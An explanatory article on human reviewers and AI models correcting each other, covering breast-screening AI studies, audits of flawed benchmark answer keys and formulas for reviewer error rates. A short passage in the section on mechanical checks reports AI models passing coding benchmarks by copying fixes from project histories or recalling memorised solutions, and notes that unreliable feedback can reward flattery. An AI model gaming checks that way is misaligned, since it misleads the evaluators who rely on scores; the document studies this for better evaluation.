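# Reciprocal human–AI correction: treating reviewers as fallible and testing corrections against outcomes

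## Why a reviewer's verdict is evidence and not the answer

In reciprocal human–AI correction, people check an AI model's outputs, the model's verdicts are used to check those people, and later facts show which of them was right. A reviewer here is a person who judges a model's output or decides a case with its help. Developers have long used reviewers to correct models, but they have less often measured how many of the corrections were wrong.

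In May 2023 Yvonne Cook, a woman in her sixties from Aberdeen, had a routine mammogram. Two readers examine every screening mammogram in the United Kingdom, and her readers saw no reason to call her back. An AI tool named Mia flagged the same images for recall. Cook went to the clinic, where a consultant confirmed a small grade 2 tumour after a scan. She tells the story in the University of Aberdeen's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*.

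*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes in full the larger comparison that her case came from. Among 10,889 women, the AI recommended recall for 1,345 whom the two readers had passed. Human arbiters looked at those scans again, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers. In its disagreements with the readers, the model was therefore right 11 times and apparently wrong more than 1,300 times. For the 1,290 women whom the arbiters did not recall, the only evidence so far is the arbiters' opinion, which in most cases took them half a minute or less to form. The three-year follow-up, which would reveal any cancers they dismissed, is not yet available.

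### How human verdicts enter AI development

People score or compare a model's outputs, and training can use those ratings as reward, shifting the model towards whatever scored well. People also write the answer keys that developers use to score models or other people. Before a release, staff or contractors may read a sample of outputs and approve the release or hold it back.

Correction by reviewers works only as well as the reviewers judge. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, warn that unreliable feedback can reward behaviour that merely looks good, such as a misleading answer or flattery. To measure how accurate ordinary raters are at a realistic task, they asked 475 people recruited online to check the factual accuracy of a total of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The raters matched the answer key 75.1% of the time, while an AI fact-checker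 with a search engine matched it 87.7% of the time. The key came from other human raters, chosen for quality, so both percentages measure agreement with those raters' opinions.

In active learning, an algorithm picks the examples it most needs a person to label. Donmez and Carbonell (2008), in *Proactive learning*, pointed out that the standard theory assumed this person was infallible, always willing to answer, and indifferent to cost. They called these assumptions unrealistic.

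Suppose 5 of the 100 labels in an answer key are wrong. A flawless model then scores 95, while a model that reproduces the annotators' mistakes scores 100, so a developer who relies on the score picks the worse model. A model trained on the same labels also learns the mistakes.

### Terms for being right and wrong

An outcome is a fact that settles whether a judgement was right and does not depend on the opinion being tested. The second condition is easy to violate. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran a Google system on 115,973 British mammograms. The AI caught 91.3% of the cancers that screening had found at the time. When the researchers also counted cancers that came to light over 39 months of follow-up, its share fell to 54.1%. The first count leaves out every cancer that the human readers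 missed, so which cancers it includes depends on the readers' opinions.

Two rates describe how well a person or model judges. Sensitivity is the share of real faults they flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases they flag. Measured against the 39-month outcome, the first human reader in the study by Kelly and colleagues had a sensitivity of 43.7% and a false-alarm rate of 4.8%, compared with 54.1% and 5.7% for the AI. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the sensitivity gives the net detection rate, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The reader's was about 0.39 and the AI's about 0.48. Some of the later cancers were probably invisible or absent on the day of the scan, so nobody could have scored 1.

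Errors also differ in whether a second opinion helps. A random error, such as a tired reader overlooking a shadow, varies from case to case, and another reader will often catch it. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* reports that, in a screening programme with two independent readers, one of the two had scored the scan negative in 23% of the cancers the programme found. A systematic error recurs in the same direction on the same kind of case, so adding reviewers does not average it out.

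The raters in the experiment by Jain and colleagues seem to have made both kinds of mistake. With five or six ratings per sentence, a majority vote raised their accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. If five people were each right 75% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, a majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. This comparison is rough because the number of ratings varied by sentence, but the shortfall suggests that many raters misjudged the same sentences.

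When a reviewer changes a model's verdict, the override is helpful if it corrects an error and harmful if it introduces one. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 260,739 women in Germany whose radiologists used an AI viewer. The software tagged the least suspicious scans as normal. Radiologists nevertheless recalled 1,905 women with that tag and found 20 cancers. That makes 20 helpful overrides and, judging by the follow-up tests, 1,885 harmful ones. How often people overrule a model is therefore a poor measure of whether they improve on its verdicts.

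### The four states of a case

When a person and a model each give a verdict, there are four possible combinations, and in two of them they disagree. The German study has cases of both kinds of disagreement, because its software also had an alert. The radiologist first read the scan unaided, and if she called it unsuspicious when the software had rated it highly suspicious, the viewer marked the region and prompted her to reconsider. Radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

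Finding cases that both human and AI missed requires looking at cancers that surfaced after screening. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026) later ran an AI model on the earlier scans of 46 such cancers from Bergen, Norway. The model marked the right place in 16, marked a wrong place in 11 and rated the other 19 as low risk.

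| State | What the verdicts look like | Example | What mutual correction can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | Agreement | A healthy woman's scan that the AI tags as normal and the radiologists pass | No accuracy; perhaps time |
| Only the person right | Disagreement | The 20 cancers that Eisemann and colleagues report in scans with a normal tag | The override saves the case, and the model can learn from it |
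| Only the model right | Disagreement | The 204 cancers behind accepted alerts in the same study, and the 11 that de Vries and colleagues report | The alert saves the case, and the reviewer can learn from it |
| Both wrong | Agreement, or two different mistakes | The 30 cancers that neither the screening nor the AI located in the data of Moshina and colleagues | Nothing, until new evidence enters |

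In the two middle rows, the right answer is recoverable because one of the two parties already has it, but they may still not settle on it. One woman in the Norwegian data was 63 when she was screened in 2019. The AI gave her scan its highest risk score and marked the spot where doctors diagnosed a tumour in 2021. Three experienced radiologists later reviewed the scan, knowing where the tumour was, and still saw nothing there that warranted a recall. If the alert had appeared in 2019, a reader would quite likely have dismissed it.

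Letting a person overrule a model can make the pair less accurate than the model alone. In an invented set of 100 cases with yes-or-no verdicts, both are right in 70, only the person in 8, only the model in 15, and neither in 7. The person alone scores 78 and the model alone 85. Resolving every disagreement correctly would give 93, the most that discussion between them could achieve. Overrides improve on the model's score only if more of them help than hurt. If the person has the final say and overrules the model in all 8 cases where that helps, but also in 10 of the 15 where it hurts, the pair scores 83, which is worse than the model alone.

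When two parties agree on a wrong answer, they often can't tell this from agreeing on a right one. Luo and Gao (2026) describe a version of this problem in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*. At Meta, they build automated judges for chat agents that serve merchants' customers. Raters who mark nearly every conversation as free of a given defect agree almost perfectly. Once they start to notice more of the real defects, their agreement can fall even as their labels improve. Luo and Gao therefore keep agreement as a diagnostic and measure accuracy against an independent audit.

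In the Norwegian data, the new evidence was the later diagnosis. One 2018 scan showed a mass that the reviewing radiologists, in hindsight, called obvious. The original readers had missed it, and the AI had marked a different spot. A year later the woman had an 18-millimetre tumour.

### The loop in outline

A procedure that uses the middle rows starts by having the reviewer and the model each decide before seeing the other's verdict. De Vries and colleagues withheld the AI's opinion until the two readers and any arbiter had finished, so they can credit the 11 extra cancers to its use. Without this separation, the verdicts tend to converge. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times, describes a controlled study in which people labelled texts while seeing an AI's suggestions. They worked no faster, but they grew more confident and their labels shifted towards the suggestions.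 The same model later scored higher against the labels they had approved.

Someone then compares the verdicts and sets aside the disagreements to be resolved. They should include a sample of the agreements, because reviewers can agree on a wrong verdict and nothing else will reveal those mistakes.

Resolution uses the outcome wherever one exists. When the outcome is missing or years away, the case goes to adjudication, where other people decide it, preferably with more expertise or more evidence. Adjudication is still a human verdict and can be wrong. In the Scottish study, four of the 11 extra cancers had already gone to arbitration during routine reading, and those women had not been recalled.

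In the last step, Luo and Gao use each disagreement to update one of three things: the label if the person erred, the written guideline if it was unclear or incomplete, or the automated judge. They also separate failures of the agent from gaps in the merchant's data. If an agent tells a customer that a parcel will arrive in three days, but the merchant never supplied its delivery times, retraining the model won't fix the problem. Changing the guideline also means rechecking every earlier verdict made under the old wording.

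Luo and Gao report that their human reviewers and automated judges improved together over repeated audits. They are cautious about this result because the studies were observational and the human reference had to be revised along the way, so the improvement may have causes other than the audit loop.

The idea that both people and AI should learn when they work together is older than current AI models. Schwartz, Te'Eni and Yahav (2023), in *Reciprocal Human Machine Learning (RHML)*, take it from the educational theorist Jörg's account of learning in pairs and from Havruta, the Jewish tradition of studying texts with a partner. *Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning* turns it into a theory and a working system for classifying messages. The idea is still uncommon in research. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, reviewed 50 works on people and AI working together and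 found only 7 in which both adapted.

### Questions that no outcome settles

The discussion so far has been about questions with checkable answers, such as whether a tumour is present. Many things that reviewers judge have no such answer, and reviewers can disagree about them without anyone being mistaken.

Tallam describes a public-service chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the rules are accurate, while another fails it because a citizen who followed it would apply too late. They are judging different things, so someone with authority has to decide what the chatbot is for before either verdict can count as right. After that, much of the dispute can be settled by checking whether the answer includes the deadline. In another of her examples, reviewers disagree over whether a customer-service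 bot should offer a refund at once or first try to fix the problem. This is a policy choice, and Tallam argues that the institution should make it rather than leave it to a majority vote among hired annotators. Her opinion piece offers no data on this point, but it is hard to see what data could settle it.

Most real tasks mix the two kinds of question. In the Scottish study, the live AI check found 11 extra cancers and raised the number of recalls by 11.3%. A simulation by de Vries and colleagues estimated that a stricter setting would have found 10 extra cancers and raised recalls by 9.3%. Follow-up can establish how many cancers each setting catches, but not how many healthy women a screening programme should call back, with the worry and tests that brings, to find one more cancer. Reviewers have no sensitivity or false-alarm rate on that second question. Once the institution has decided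 it, a correction loop can still check whether reviewers and the model apply the decision consistently.

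## Choosing an outcome measure and checking the answer key

Evaluators must decide which facts will count as the truth before they can measure a reviewer or a model. A correction loop can use later events, automated checks, or a fresh judgement by experts who had no part in the first one. All three involve human judgement, but at different points.

### Later events

An election result does not depend on what a forecaster expected, which is the main reason to prefer later events as outcome measures. The main drawback is the wait. By the time de Vries and colleagues have their three-year follow-up, the clinics may well be using a different version of the AI. Forecasters can pick questions that resolve within weeks, but often nobody needs those questions answered.

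Somebody also has to pay for the follow-up. In screening, each scan has to be linked to years of hospital records, and women who move abroad drop out of the count. The event shows only whether the verdict was right, not whether the reasoning behind it was sound. For forecasts stated as probabilities, a single event shows very little. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain and the day stays dry, she may still have judged well, and checking that takes a long run of her forecasts. In some settings, the event is observed only for the cases somebody acted on. For example, a doctor biopsies the women she recalls and not the others.

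Later events are a misleading outcome measure when the rule for counting them is loose. A follow-up period shorter than the 39 months that Kelly and colleagues used would have left out some tumours that the readers missed, and a longer one would have included more that had not yet begun at the time of the reading. A forecasting question about whether two countries will reach a trade deal by June needs a written definition of a deal and a person to apply it. Anyone who picks the period or the definition after seeing the results can pick the one that makes their model look best, so the people who build the loop should fix both in advance.

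### Mechanical checks

A program can check an answer immediately, repeatedly and at almost no cost. The research organisation Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) in advanced mathematics. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model submits a short piece of code that must produce the answer within 30 seconds, and a grading program marks the answer right or wrong.

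People do the laborious part of an automatic check beforehand, when they write the questions, answers or tests, and the check covers only what they thought to include. A program that compares final answers does not check the reasoning behind them. A software test suite runs the code and compares its behaviour with what the test writers expect, so it misses any fault for which nobody wrote a test.

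Formal proof is the strictest mechanical check. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes 68 mathematical problems for which models must write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. A faulty proof cannot pass, as long as the formal statement of the problem matches what the mathematicians intended. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already translated 50 of the problems into Lean. Epoch AI used an AI to translate the other 18 and reviewed the results, but warned that its staff are not Lean experts. If one of those translations is wrong, a model could get full credit for proving a different theorem from the one intended.

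Models can also pass a check without doing the work the check is meant to measure. Many coding benchmarks take their tasks from public software projects, whose later versions contain the solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped one such benchmark after finding that some models had copied fixes from the projects' records of past changes.

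Memorised solutions are harder to catch. In one task, the hidden tests require a parameter name that the task description does not explicitly ask for. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) quotes GPT-5.2's written reasoning, in which the model recalled roughly when the project had introduced that parameter and added it to its solution. The same model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

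### Expert re-adjudication

Nobody can write a test suite for a chatbot's medical advice, and a patient's later health seldom shows whether a particular sentence was true, so the remaining option is adjudication. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, adjudicated chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Medical professionals, students and AI researchers first marked errors section by section, and GPT-5 then searched the same answers for errors. The 834 sections with some sign of an error went to medical experts and, separately, to fact-checkers who had to find supporting evidence.

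In 70% of the comparisons between a first annotator and a medical expert, the expert saw an error in a section the annotator had passed. The reverse happened in under 3%. These figures overstate how often annotators miss errors in general, because 95% of the 834 sections came from disagreements. The procedure may also have widened the gap, since the adjudicators read the comments of whoever had suspected an error.

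Two medical experts judging the same section still disagreed on 22 of 114 sections (19%) in the second look, and pairs of fact-checkers disagreed on 66 of 203 (33%). A single expert verdict is a better reference than a single first-pass verdict, but these disagreements show that it is also sometimes wrong.

Re-adjudication can take days or weeks, and it uses the time of experts who are scarce. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) treats physicians' attention as the limiting factor in such work, because a team can buy more computing time but not many more doctors' hours. Re-adjudication also misses every error that nobody thought to refer to the experts.

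Whoever picks the experts, or shows them the hoped-for answer, can influence the result. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) measured a mild form of this in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* by having people re-annotate four collections of photographs. On some collections, people who saw a proposed name for an object chose that name more often than people who saw no proposal. The effect was weak or absent on a collection of street scenes.

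A loop can combine these outcomes. A software team might run tests on every patch, have engineers re-examine a sample of those that passed, and count how many patches somebody later had to undo. If the three measures give conflicting results, at least one of them is not measuring what the team wanted.

### What audits of answer keys have found

An answer key consists of earlier human or machine judgements, so it has an error rate too. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks drawn from real bug reports, and its key is a set of hidden tests that a model's patch must pass. To build it in 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and removed the faulty ones. In 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the remaining tasks, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

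OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks were flawed. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. One set of tests looks for a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a patch that does the same job under another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests covered things the description left out. One task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a fix for three. The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model had struggled with. The 82 tasks found to be flawed are about 16% of the full set, and OpenAI did not re-examine the 362 tasks outside the 138 in this audit.

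OpenAI then recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for 731 tasks and flagged 286. AI agents investigated those 286 under a researcher's supervision and judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

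Some of these tests were too lenient and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in only 4.1%. With those tasks excluded, both counts suggest that a sound solution could fail on roughly 23–25% of the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set on the forum LessWrong, found a similar share of unsolvable tasks, 15–24%. A model that passed every task except these would score about 76%. Frontier models had reached 80.3%, so some of their passes probably came from lucky guesses, memory or copying.

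Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, and that people would check the flags. A month later, Epoch AI released a second version that corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors small but critical. Scores rose across the board after the revision, but the ranking of models stayed similar.

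In the medical case, an AI model had helped write the answer key. MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can calculate a clinical score from a patient's notes, such as one used to decide on hospital admission. GPT-4 extracted the relevant values from the notes, and scripts combined them to produce the stored answers. Ye and colleagues found an albumin value that GPT-4 had apparently taken from a haemoglobin reading, and a script that counted one part of a coma scale twice. One question asked for a correction for high blood sugar in a patient whose blood sugar was low.

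To find such errors, they ran five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro on each of the 1,047 test questions without showing them the stored answer. The copies agreed sufficiently on 887. On 286 of those, they either gave an answer that differed from the stored one by more than 5% or concluded that the question could not be answered from the notes, which suggests that at least 27% of the stored answers were wrong. Physicians then worked out the answers to 50 of the most disputed questions, in most cases without seeing the stored answer or the new one. The new answers matched the physicians' on 37 of the 50, and the stored answers matched on 10.

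This is good evidence that the new key is better where the two differ most, but results from those 50 questions provide little evidence about the rest. Only one physician judged each question, and no physician checked a sample of the 601 on which the old and new answers agreed. Five copies of one model may also repeat the same misreading. Still, the choice of key made a large difference. Ye and colleagues estimate that scoring with the old key understated the accuracy of leading models by 16 to 23 percentage points. They also trained two copies of a small model, one on each key. On the physicians' 50 questions, the copy trained on the new key averaged 51.9% late in training, compared with 38.4% for the copy trained on the old key.

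In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (November 2026), Guo measured errors across a whole answer key, the labels for the 50,000 photographs in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard image collection. People had already relabelled every photograph twice. Guo took the more recent relabelling as the truth and found that 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Guo then looked at the images on which all 66 image classifiers tested contradicted the original label. Annotators could decide 1,833 of these images, and the original label was wrong for 61% of them. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that every classifier had misclassified.

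Benchmark builders often make a test harder by keeping only the items that current models fail. Guo's results show that this also raises the share of wrong labels. In ImageNet-Hard, which was built this way, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet had no correct answer in the key. The relabelling is also open to dispute. It agrees with an earlier relabelling on whether a label is right for only 86% of images, and the earlier one puts the share of wrong labels in the full set at 15.7%.

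| Answer key | What pointed to the errors | Who judged them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repeated failures by OpenAI's o3 | At least six engineers per task | At least 59.4% of 138 selected tasks flawed |
| SWE-bench Pro | An automated filter | AI agents with a researcher; separately, five engineers per task | 27.4% or 34.1% of 731 tasks broken |
| FrontierMath | An AI-assisted review | Human reviewers | Errors addressed in 42% of 350 problems |
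| MedCalc-Bench | Gemini 2.5 Pro recomputing the answers | One physician per question, for 50 questions | At least 27% of 1,047 answers probably wrong |
| ImageNet validation set | People relabelling every image | The same relabelling | 11.1% of labels wrong; 61% where all 66 classifiers failed |

The percentages have different bases, so they can't be used to rank the benchmarks by quality. In every row but the last, people found the errors with the help of a model's answers or flags, even in keys that specialists had vetted. This is reciprocal correction, but models are uneven at it. When Guo asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to find wrong labels among images that classifiers had failed, the two models together caught 68% of the wrong labels. In a different collection, ImageNet-A, a human annotator found wrong labels on 10% of 140 images, and the models caught one of those labels.

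### Why checking only the disagreements inflates the score

Most of these audits started with items that looked suspect, usually because a model had failed them or contradicted the answer key. This saves expert time, because errors are much more common among those items, but it also biases the revised score upwards.

An invented benchmark has 1,000 items, and its answer key is wrong on 100 of them. The model correctly answers 765 of the 900 items with a right key and 80 of the 100 with a wrong key. On 12 of the remaining 20, it gives the same wrong answer as the key, and on the other 8 it gives a different wrong answer. Reviewers re-examine every item where the model's answer differs from the key, and they judge each one without error.

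| Items | Number | Points under the old key | Points after checking disagreements | Points under a correct key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key right, model right | 765 | 765 | 765 | 765 |
| Key right, model wrong | 135 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Key wrong, model right | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Key wrong, model makes the same mistake | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Key wrong, model makes a different mistake | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
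| Total | 1,000 | 777 | 857 | 845 |

The score rises from 77.7% to 85.7%, although the model's true accuracy is 84.5%. The revision is still worthwhile, since it reduces the error from 6.8 points to 1.2. But reviewing only disagreements can't lower the score, because reviewers never see the items where the model gained a point by making the same mistake as the key. Reviewers' own mistakes can also inflate the score. If they wrongly sided with the model on 10 of the 135 items where the key was right, its score would rise to 86.7%.

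The revision also favours the model whose disagreements guided it. Suppose a second model has the same accuracy but answers correctly on all 12 items where the first model shared the key's mistake. The revised key is still wrong on those items, so it marks the second model's correct answers as errors. The second model scores 83.3% on the revised key, 2.4 percentage points below the first model.

Shared mistakes can be far more common than in this example. In Guo's data, a typical single classifier reproduced the key's wrong label on 47% of the mislabelled images, perhaps because it had learned from labels produced in a similar way. Checking only the images where that classifier disagreed with the key would miss nearly half of the errors.

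Guo also scored models on ImageNet-Hard in two ways, and the results show how much the direction of correction matters. The first method accepted the newly found labels as well as the old ones, which raised the best model from 62.5% to 70.5%. Like a check of disagreements, this method can only add points. The stricter method accepted only labels for objects that the annotators had found in the picture, and left out pictures that contained none of ImageNet's classes. On that smaller set, the same model went from 64.3% to 65.3%, a change too small to distinguish from zero. It gained points on 26% of the answers previously marked wrong, but lost them on 13% of those previously marked right because it had named something that wasn't in the picture.

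### A fair revision

A fair revision needs some items from the agreements as well, and reviewers who do not know which answer they are expected to give.

1. Save the current key as a numbered version, and write down what counts as an error before looking at any results.
2. Collect every item on which a model and the key disagree. Models from different developers will usually turn up more errors than several copies of one model, because they are less likely to share a mistake.
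3. Draw a random sample from the items on which they agree.
4. Shuffle the two groups together and have qualified reviewers answer each item blind, without seeing the old key, the model's answer or the reason for the check. Let them reply that an item has no determinable answer.
5. Send items on which reviewers differ to a further reviewer, and only then compare the results with the key.
6. Use the sample to estimate how many errors remain among the agreements. If there are too many, check more of them.
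7. Publish the revised key under a new version number with a list of changes, and score every model again.

In the invented example, model and key disagree on 223 items and agree on 777. A random sample of 200 agreements should contain about three of the 12 hidden errors. Scaling three in 200 up to 777 gives roughly 12 errors, which brings the estimated score back to 84.5%. The estimate is loose, because finding three errors in the sample is compatible with anything from about 4 to 31 among all 777 agreements. But it limits the plausible number of hidden errors, and it requires reviewing only 423 items (the 223 disagreements plus the sample) instead of 1,000. A sample of 50 would contain no errors about 45% of the time, which could give false reassurance.

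Penquitt and colleagues checked their own revised labels as well as the originals. Experts looked for unmarked objects in 600 random images from each of three collections and in the full 500-image validation set of a fourth. In KITTI, the collection of street scenes, the original labels missed 41.5% of the visible objects and the revised labels still missed 11.6%. Some of the original omissions reflect a deliberate choice to ignore parts of the scene. Comparing the two sets of labels would not have revealed the objects that the revision still missed.

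Blind reviewers, who do not know what a model objected to, may overlook a subtle fault, as many of the first annotators in the study by Cecil and Freedman seem to have done. In its SWE-bench Pro audit, OpenAI addressed this by asking the engineers to form their own judgement from the task, the tests and the reference solution before they consulted the automated analysis. Recording a reviewer's verdict before and after reading the analysis shows how often it changed the reviewer's mind.

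Items with no determinable answer need a separate rule. Epoch AI removed 12 problems from FrontierMath. Ye and colleagues prefer to keep such questions and count a refusal to answer as correct, which also tests whether a model can detect missing information. Either choice changes what the benchmark measures, so it belongs in the list of changes.

MedCalc-Bench had reached version 1.2 by the time Ye and colleagues finished their paper, but many published results still used version 1.0. Version numbers matter because scores on the two versions cannot be compared directly. Ye and colleagues released their new answers both before and after the physicians' corrections, so others can see what the physicians changed.

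The work needed to rescore models depends on where the fault was. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two corrections from January 2026. In one, the grading program was at fault, so Epoch AI could re-mark the models' existing answers. In the other, the problem itself was wrong, so models had to attempt it again. Epoch AI reran only those that had scored above 10% on that tier, which saved money and probably changed little, but gave the weaker models no chance to gain the point.

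## Measuring how often reviewers are wrong

A team with an audited answer key can score its reviewers as well as its models. For yes-or-no verdicts, it needs each reviewer's sensitivity and false-alarm rate. It can then estimate how many outputs are actually faulty and how much to trust a single flag.

Take a reviewer who reads 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are faulty. Her sensitivity is 0.70 and her false-alarm rate is 0.10, so her verdicts divide up like this:

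| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 90 | 160 |
| Passed | 30 | 810 | 840 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

She flags 16% of the outputs although only 10% are faulty, and more than half of her flags are false alarms. This can happen to a careful reviewer because sound outputs outnumber faulty ones nine to one, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. She judges 880 of the 1,000 outputs correctly, while someone who passed everything unread would be right on 900. Overall accuracy is therefore a bad way to compare reviewers when faults are rare.

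### From the flag rate to the fault rate

Flags come from faulty outputs that the reviewer catches and from sound outputs that she flags by mistake. Write S for her sensitivity, F for her false-alarm rate and p for the share of outputs that are faulty:

flag rate = S × p + F × (1 − p) = F + (S − F) × p

S − F is the net detection rate, which a team can also monitor in live use. In words, the equation is:

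observed flag rate = false-alarm rate + net detection rate × true fault rate

In the example, 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.16. A team usually knows the flag rate and wants the fault rate, so it turns the equation round:

true fault rate = (observed flag rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ net detection rate

Here, (0.16 − 0.10) ÷ 0.60 gives back the 10%. Rogan and Gladen described this correction in 1978 as a way to use results from an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a disease is.

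The division magnifies any mistake in the two rates. If the reviewer's false-alarm rate is 0.13 but the team believes it is 0.10, she will flag 18.7% of the outputs and the formula will return a fault rate of 14.5%. A reviewer with a net detection rate near zero flags sound and faulty outputs about equally often, so her flag rate carries almost no information about faults. The formula can also return a negative number, for instance when a reviewer with an assumed false-alarm rate of 0.10 flags 8% of a batch. Then either the batch was unusual by chance or her false-alarm rate on it is lower than the team thought.

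In the same table, 70 of the 160 flagged outputs are faulty, so a flag raises the probability of a fault from 10% to 44%. If a second reviewer with the same rates but independent errors read those 160 outputs, she would flag 49 of the 70 faulty ones and 9 of the 90 sound ones. Of the 58 outputs with two flags, 49 would be faulty, or about 84%. Each independent flag multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.70 ÷ 0.10 = 7, from 1:9 to 7:9 to 49:9.

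These probabilities depend on how common faults are. If only 1% of outputs were faulty, one flag from the same reviewer would mean a 7% chance of a fault. As a team improves its model, its reviewers' flags therefore become less likely to be correct, even though the reviewers have not changed.

### Planted cases, blind repeats and expert audits

The team mixes planted cases, whose answers it already knows, into a reviewer's normal work. It needs faulty cases to measure her sensitivity, the share of faults she catches, and sound cases to measure her false-alarm rate, the share of sound work she flags. It also needs a fair number of each, because even 50 leaves a wide margin of error. If she catches 35 of 50 faulty cases, her measured sensitivity is 70%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%. If she flags 5 of 50 sound cases, her measured false-alarm rate is 10%, but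 the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 21%.

The rates also apply only to faults like the planted ones. A reviewer looks better than she is if the planted faults are obvious or if she recognises them as tests. Past errors that a later outcome exposed are better to plant than invented ones, because they got past at least one reviewer in real work.

In a blind repeat, the reviewer judges a case again after enough time to forget it, without seeing her earlier verdict. This needs no answer key, because when her two verdicts conflict, one of them must be wrong. Her error rate is therefore at least half her rate of conflict. The reviewer in the example is wrong 12% of the time. If her mistakes varied at random from one reading to the next, she would contradict herself on about 20% of outputs, which implies an error rate of at least 10%. But if all her mistakes were systematic, she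 would never contradict herself despite having the same error rate, so consistent verdicts do not show that a reviewer is accurate.

In an expert audit, an expert adjudicates a sample of a reviewer's finished work. The sample must include outputs she passed, or the expert can't estimate how many faults she missed. Suppose he checks 80 of the 160 outputs she flagged and 80 of the 840 she passed. He should find about 35 faults in the first group and about three in the second. This scales up to 70 faults caught and roughly 30 missed, which recovers her sensitivity of 0.70. But the estimate of 30 is based on only three cases, and that uncertainty alone puts her sensitivity anywhere between about 44% and 86%, so the expert should spend more of his time on the outputs she passed.

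How an audit allocates its checks can matter as much as how many it makes. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence, drew a random sample from each group and weighted the results by group size. The method works even if the stated confidence is badly wrong, because the confidence is used only to sort the answers. With 200 checked answers split equally between the groups, the estimate of the model's accuracy was typically off by 4.6 percentage points. Splitting the 200 in proportion to group size reduced the error to 2.5 points, because most answers were in a few large groups that an equal split undersampled.

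### Two tests with planted errors

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in an AI judge's output to see whether experts would notice. The EduPanel system scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on ten such qualities without seeing the AI's assessment. They then saw its score and reasons for each item, rated how far they agreed, and could change their own score. The researchers warned them that the AI could be wrong, but did not tell them that some of its scores had been deliberately changed by at least two points.

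The experts rejected 44% of the 26 valid planted errors and 10% of the correct AI scores, which gives a net detection rate of 0.34. A rejection here means an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5, and a looser threshold would have raised both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. Larger errors were easier to notice. The experts caught 29% of errors that were two points off and 55% of those four points off. They also caught undeserved praise more often than undeserved criticism (51% against 40%).

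About a quarter of the scores in this comparison were planted errors, so an expert's rejection was right nearly 60% of the time. If only a tenth of the AI's scores were wrong in ordinary use, the formula implies that a rejection would be right about a third of the time, given the same rates.

Experts seldom changed their own scores, revising 21% of them where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad AI score without revising their own. But an expert who has already scored a video well should keep her score when she sees a wrong one from the AI, so a low revision rate on planted errors is partly good news. A low rate is more worrying where the AI was right, because the experts had plenty to correct. Before seeing the AI's opinion, they were off by 0.87 points on average on the items without planted scores.

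The experts might do worse on natural errors, because the researchers left out planted errors that an expert could not have verified from the video or on which expert opinion was unclear. One researcher settled the answer key after reading the AI's comments, which weakens the key, but the detection results barely changed when Dong and colleagues replaced it with a consensus of the experts' blind scores.

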